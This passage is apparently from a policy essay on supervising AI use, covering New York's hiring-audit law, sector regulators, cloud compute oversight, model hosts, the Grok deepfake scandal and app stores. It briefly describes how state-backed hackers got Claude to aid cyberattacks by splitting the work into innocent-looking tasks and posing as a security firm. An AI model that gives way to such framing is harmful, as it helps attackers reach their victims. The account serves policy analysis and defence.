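The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the New York law does not require employers to stop using a tool with a low ratio, and relies instead on publicity and other laws against discrimination.

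In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. An employer can reasonably say that its recruiters make up their own minds, and an outsider cannot check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report may or may not indicate a violation.

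If only one in five of the 391 employers had used a covered tool, and all 18 reports came from that group, fewer than a quarter of the employers required to publish would have done so. The true share is unknown, which is a serious problem for a law based on transparency. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

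The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in the two years after enforcement began. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them did not reach the right department.

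The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. A full investigation might have cleared some of those companies, but the size of the difference suggests the department was missing a lot. The auditors were applying the same law, so its vague scope cannot fully explain the difference.

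A system based on complaints is especially weak here because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so most have no reason to complain about a missing notice. The department could have found more by checking companies at random, asking vendors for lists of their New York customers, and requiring employers that claimed an exemption to explain why.

The New York evidence therefore counts against this law's design more than against regulating uses in general. The EU's rules avoid some of the law's mistakes. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it does not materially influence decisions, but the provider must document its reasons. It cannot claim that exemption if the system profiles individuals, as many hiring tools do. Providers must also enter most high-risk systems in an EU database. This will give officials a starting list of products,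 but not of every private employer that uses them, so they will have to search for employers much as New York's officials do.

### Where sector regulators succeed

Supporters of regulating uses can reply that governments have long supervised large numbers of businesses. Food inspectors need to know where the kitchens are, be able to enter them, and recognise a problem, but they aren't expected to visit every kitchen every day.

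American bank supervisors meet these conditions. They oversee fewer than 5,000 insured banks, and examiners visit regularly without waiting for a customer to complain. In 2011 their guidance told banks to keep an inventory of their mathematical models and to have the models tested by people who did not build them. An examiner asking about a new AI system for judging loans could start from that inventory, and the bank would have to answer seriously because the same examiner judges the rest of its business.

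Medical regulation also works fairly well, including for modified models. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by 2025. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its software can submit a plan for the changes and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This handles frequent updates more sensibly than a compute threshold does, because the regulator considers how the changes could affect patients. But the system does not cover a doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot for advice, because nobody sold the chatbot for a medical purpose.

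Employment is much harder to supervise. The United States has about six million employers, most of which need no licence to hire, and the federal agency that enforces the discrimination laws depends largely on complaints. In 2023 it obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software had automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The case began after a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few applicants would think of trying that, and it exposes discrimination only if the software uses a simple rule.

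Enforcement by existing regulators also changes with political priorities. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which a practice harms one group more than another but there is no proof of intent. Many complaints about hiring software are of this kind. The laws still exist, but a rejected applicant is now less likely to get the federal government's help in enforcing them.

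Sector regulators are therefore most effective where businesses need a licence, already keep records and expect regular inspections. These businesses include banks, hospitals, insurers, airlines and power companies, which are among the places where a faulty AI system could do the most damage. They don't include most employers and landlords, or the anonymous person who modifies an open-weight model at home, whom no sector regulator has reason to inspect.

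Even good sector regulators may miss a fault that starts in the underlying model. Suppose a widely used model tends to misread foreign names. A bank examiner might notice a few strange loan refusals, a labour inspector a few odd job rejections, and a hospital regulator some mixed-up records. Each would probably blame the product they were inspecting, and none could demand the developer's test results.

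The EU has begun to connect these levels of supervision. A national authority that needs information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to request it from the developer, and the Office has opened a channel for businesses to report the developer of a model they build on. Those businesses may notice faults before any official does. In the United States, CAISI cannot order a developer to answer a bank supervisor's questions.

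## Whether cloud providers, model hosts and app stores can help

No regulator can visit every business that adapts or uses a model, but most of these businesses depend on a much smaller number of distributors. The businesses rent computing power from a cloud company, send requests to a developer's servers, download weights from a hosting site or reach customers through an app store. Distributors keep records that officials lack, and can often cut off a customer within minutes. Governments already rely on intermediaries in other fields, such as banks, which must check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

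### Cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would keep records on customers who use enough compute to build frontier models, check what those customers tell the government, and cut off any who break the rules. If a developer failed to report a large training run, the government could then find out from the company that supplied the compute.

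A cloud company already collects much of the necessary information to send its bills. It knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate how much computing the customer could have done:

compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 34% of that speed, 40,000 of them would take about 90 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take closer to 60,000 chips. Either way, very few customers rent that many, so a cloud provider would have few customers to check.

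Power use and the traffic between machines can also show whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But the provider can't tell what data went into the model, or whether the customer tested it for dangerous capabilities, without looking at the customer's code and data, which cloud companies normally promise not to do. Some newer chips have secure areas that might let a customer prove these facts without revealing anything else, though Heim and colleagues considered the technique unproven in commercial use.

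A customer could also hide a large run by splitting it among several providers or disguising its pattern of computation. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers watch the rate of computing as well as the total, and share information with one another. A harder problem is that many leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to their cloud providers. Google would be checking itself, and Amazon would be checking Anthropic, in which it has invested. Both sides would profit from a false report, so Heim and colleagues want outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Cloud records are therefore most useful for finding developers that officials don't already know about.

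### What American law asks of cloud companies

The US Commerce Department proposed rules for cloud companies in January 2024. The draft, which Justia (2024) reproduces, would have required American providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the draft did not clearly define which services it covered or what counted as an adequate check. Heim and colleagues thought the draft was too broad. They would check only customers with enough compute for frontier AI, but would include Americans.

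The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a draft when the policy tracker AGORA collected its text in March 2025, and there is no public sign that the department has finished it since. The rule's duty to report training runs came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked. Its identity checks rest on an order that Trump signed in January 2021. In March 2026 a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) extended the national emergency behind that order, so the department could probably still finalize the identity checks.

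Commerce has meanwhile approached cloud companies through export controls. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power is not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and narrows that exemption. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, says the rule will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

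Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. Running at 34% of peak speed, these chips would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only five months to match the compute that the formula gives for DeepSeek's V3. The rule therefore reaches customers who could train efficient models that compute thresholds miss. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

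The rule also partly answers Heim and colleagues' objection to their own proposal, that customers will move to countries with weaker oversight. It applies to American chip technology wherever the chips are, so moving the work to another country doesn't help unless the customer can find other chips. But the need for a licence depends on where the customer's parent company is based, not on what the customer does. An American or British company could rent the same chips to train a dangerous model, and officials would learn nothing about it from this rule.

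Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access directly. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a milder bill from June that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Both bills, like the November rule, are mainly about China, and none of these measures would give officials the general record of large training runs that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

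### Developers that run their own models

A developer that serves its model through an app or API can see far more than a cloud company, because it receives users' requests. It can search them for signs of misuse, examine an account's history and ban the customer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model they worked for a security company. Anthropic noticed the pattern, banned the accounts and warned the victims, but a few break-ins had already succeeded.

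In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of a different kind of misuse, in which they used about 24,000 false accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models to copy its abilities. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, or over 16 million in all. It said one reselling network had run more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers.

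The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, about as many as a busy office worker might have in a few months. Few would have looked suspicious individually. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts and tracing the connections between them. A regulator examining a sample of customers would probably have missed those connections. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

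But banning the accounts did not retrieve the answers. The s1 paper reported a dramatic improvement in a model's mathematics from only 1,000 good examples, so even the smallest of these campaigns could have been valuable. Anthropic also can't count the campaigns it failed to notice. It had a commercial interest and used the findings to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. Outsiders lacked the logs needed to check its figures.

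The law requires little of developers here. The EU's code of practice commits signatories to monitoring their most capable models after release, and the AI Office asked companies in August how they do so. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. California's SB 53 would not normally require a report on mass copying or a failed cyberattack, because neither causes catastrophic harm.

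### Model-hosting sites

Hosting sites offer models that people can download and modify, so the sites rarely see the requests people make to those models. They see the files, the descriptions, the accounts that upload them and the number of downloads. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used this public information to study models that produce realistic images of real people.

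Researchers first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI images. Users uploaded 34,439 of these models between November 2022 and December 2024, and the models were downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers then labelled 15,349 versions of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,000 of them targeted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women.

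Most of the celebrity models were small add-ons that adapt an existing image generator. Someone can make one from 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a good home computer, which is far too little computing to make that person a provider under the EU's one-third rule. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate images, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. This method probably undercounts the people who intended to make sexual images, since sites forbid users to advertise that purpose.

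The sites' own rules seem to have mattered. Hugging Face prohibited content that depicts people without their consent, and 4% of the models that Hawkins and colleagues examined there targeted real people. The share was 18% on Civitai, which banned sexual images of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban the models that could make them. The two samples were selected slightly differently, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Civitai was much stricter about child abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce it, and the researchers found no model built to make realistic images of children.

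Hosts could also act against the most active uploaders. One Civitai user had posted 975 celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. Banning the few most active uploaders would slow the supply of these models, though they could open new accounts.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. In July the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, whose written policy already prohibited them. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 on Hugging Face in their narrower search. The ban still made these models harder to find, since most of Civitai's collection had not reappeared on that site. But a rule on one site achieves much less if other hosts don't enforce theirs, and no host can delete copies that people have already downloaded.

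The law mostly deals with the resulting images. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to have a procedure for reports of illegal content. Since May 2026, the American Take It Down Act has required websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request if the victim did not consent to their publication. The American law covers the images but not the models that can produce them, so a host could comply and still offer such a model. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent may help, but it is unclear whether a small add-on file counts as an AI system.

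### The Grok scandal

In January 2026 one company, xAI, both developed the chatbot Grok and distributed it through its social network, X. Users could reply to a photograph of a clothed person and ask Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the result publicly in the same conversation. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that Grok produced more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about 3 million in 11 days, an average of more than 11,000 an hour. Outsiders had to estimate from samples of public posts, but the company had the exact figures in its records.

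It could also have switched off the feature at any time. X's leaders at first dismissed the reports, and the company later limited image generation for some users. xAI saw what was happening and profited from the attention. This is strong evidence that a distributor won't necessarily intervene when it can see a problem.

Governments responded in very different ways:

| Place | Response in January 2026 |
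|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| India | Demanded an immediate audit and threatened to end X's legal protection from liability for users' posts |
| European Union | Opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act |
| United Kingdom | The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation |
| United States | The Senate passed a bill to strengthen victims' rights; users filed a class action against xAI |

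Blocking Grok stopped the harm fastest, but it also took a general-purpose chatbot away from everyone in those countries. The European and British investigations could change how X operates, but they take much longer. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and did not impose a fine until two years later. Lau and colleagues point out that because Grok was part of a social network, governments mostly used content moderation laws, which take effect after people have posted something harmful.

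The EU has tried to give one authority more responsibility for such products. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes amendments, under negotiation by the EU's legislators in May 2026, that would give the AI Office sole authority over two groups of AI systems: those whose maker also trained the underlying model, and those built into the very large platforms that the Digital Services Act covers. Grok belongs to both groups. The platform provision would matter more when a social network or online shop adds another developer's chatbot, which a national authority would otherwise supervise.

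This arrangement makes sense, since the Commission already supervises those platforms and can fine them up to 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act. Officials could compare what a company says about its model with what its platform reports about users. But Christoph warns that the extra work would strain an already understaffed office.

### App stores

App stores review AI apps before listing them and know which ones people download, but they don't see what users ask the apps to do. Their main power is to remove an app. According to an NBC News report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. For a company with hundreds of millions of mobile users, that threat may be more immediate than a government investigation. Removal would have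 a limited effect, though, because people can also use Grok through a web browser.

Apple and Google have not policed their app stores consistently. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of apps in each store that could digitally undress people, though both companies' rules forbid sexual exploitation. The companies had an incentive to overlook these apps, since they take a share of what users pay. The EU treats both stores as very large platforms, so the companies must assess and reduce the risks the stores create. A California law that takes effect in January 2027 will require the stores to tell apps a user's age range. This should help chatbot companies apply rules for children, but the law does not require the stores to examine the models behind the apps.

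### Privacy and private power

Distributors can't look for misuse without also monitoring customers who have done nothing wrong. A cloud company intrudes fairly little when it counts the chips a large business rents, but a chatbot company intrudes much more when it searches conversations about someone's health or marriage. Governments may also demand the records. Heim and colleagues cite American intelligence orders that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. Foreign customers might reasonably avoid a provider that gathered even more information for officials. If a law forced American companies to search conversations for the government, courts might treat those searches as the government's own, as the Supreme Court did with drug tests of railway workers.

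A narrow duty would avoid much of this problem. Cloud companies could report only the largest training runs, and developers could report confirmed cases of serious misuse without sending every suspicious conversation to the police. But somebody has to decide which cases are serious enough to report. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent conversations and considered telling the police, but decided that the threat was not imminent. The account's owner opened a second account and, in February 2026, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If companies reported every violent conversation, the police would receive too many reports about novelists and angry teenagers. Some judgement is therefore unavoidable, but it is much harder to justify letting each company choose its own threshold in private.

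Companies can also restrict too much. A start-up that loses its cloud account may have to close before it can prove its innocence, and Civitai changed its policy because of payment companies, which voters did not choose. The EU's Digital Services Act offers some protection by requiring hosts to give reasons when they remove content and requiring most online platforms to hear complaints. Heim and colleagues likewise propose that governments set formal rules for when a cloud company may deny a customer computing power, with a way to appeal. Without such rules, asking distributors to do more would give a few large companies power over their customers, some of whom are also their competitors.

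### Models on private machines

None of these distributors can see what someone does with a model on their own computer. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 15 million downloads but could not count the images people made. One person may have downloaded a model and never used it, while another may have made thousands of images and shared them privately.

Large models are only a little easier to watch. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory if each parameter uses one byte. Sixteen H100s can hold it, and they have about 2% of the computing power that triggers the new American licence rule. A company could buy those chips, or rent them and look like thousands of other customers. Once compressed, a model with 32 billion parameters can run on a good gaming computer. Cloud oversight can therefore help officials find people who train frontier models, but it is a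 poor way to find people who use open ones.

The best opportunities to intervene come before a model is downloaded and after someone misuses it. A developer can decide not to publish the weights, or remove dangerous material from the training data. A host can refuse a modified version that has an obviously harmful purpose. After misuse, a social network can remove the images, a bank can stop a fraudulent payment, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order. Police can search a suspect's computer with a warrant, but they need a victim or a witness to lead them to it.
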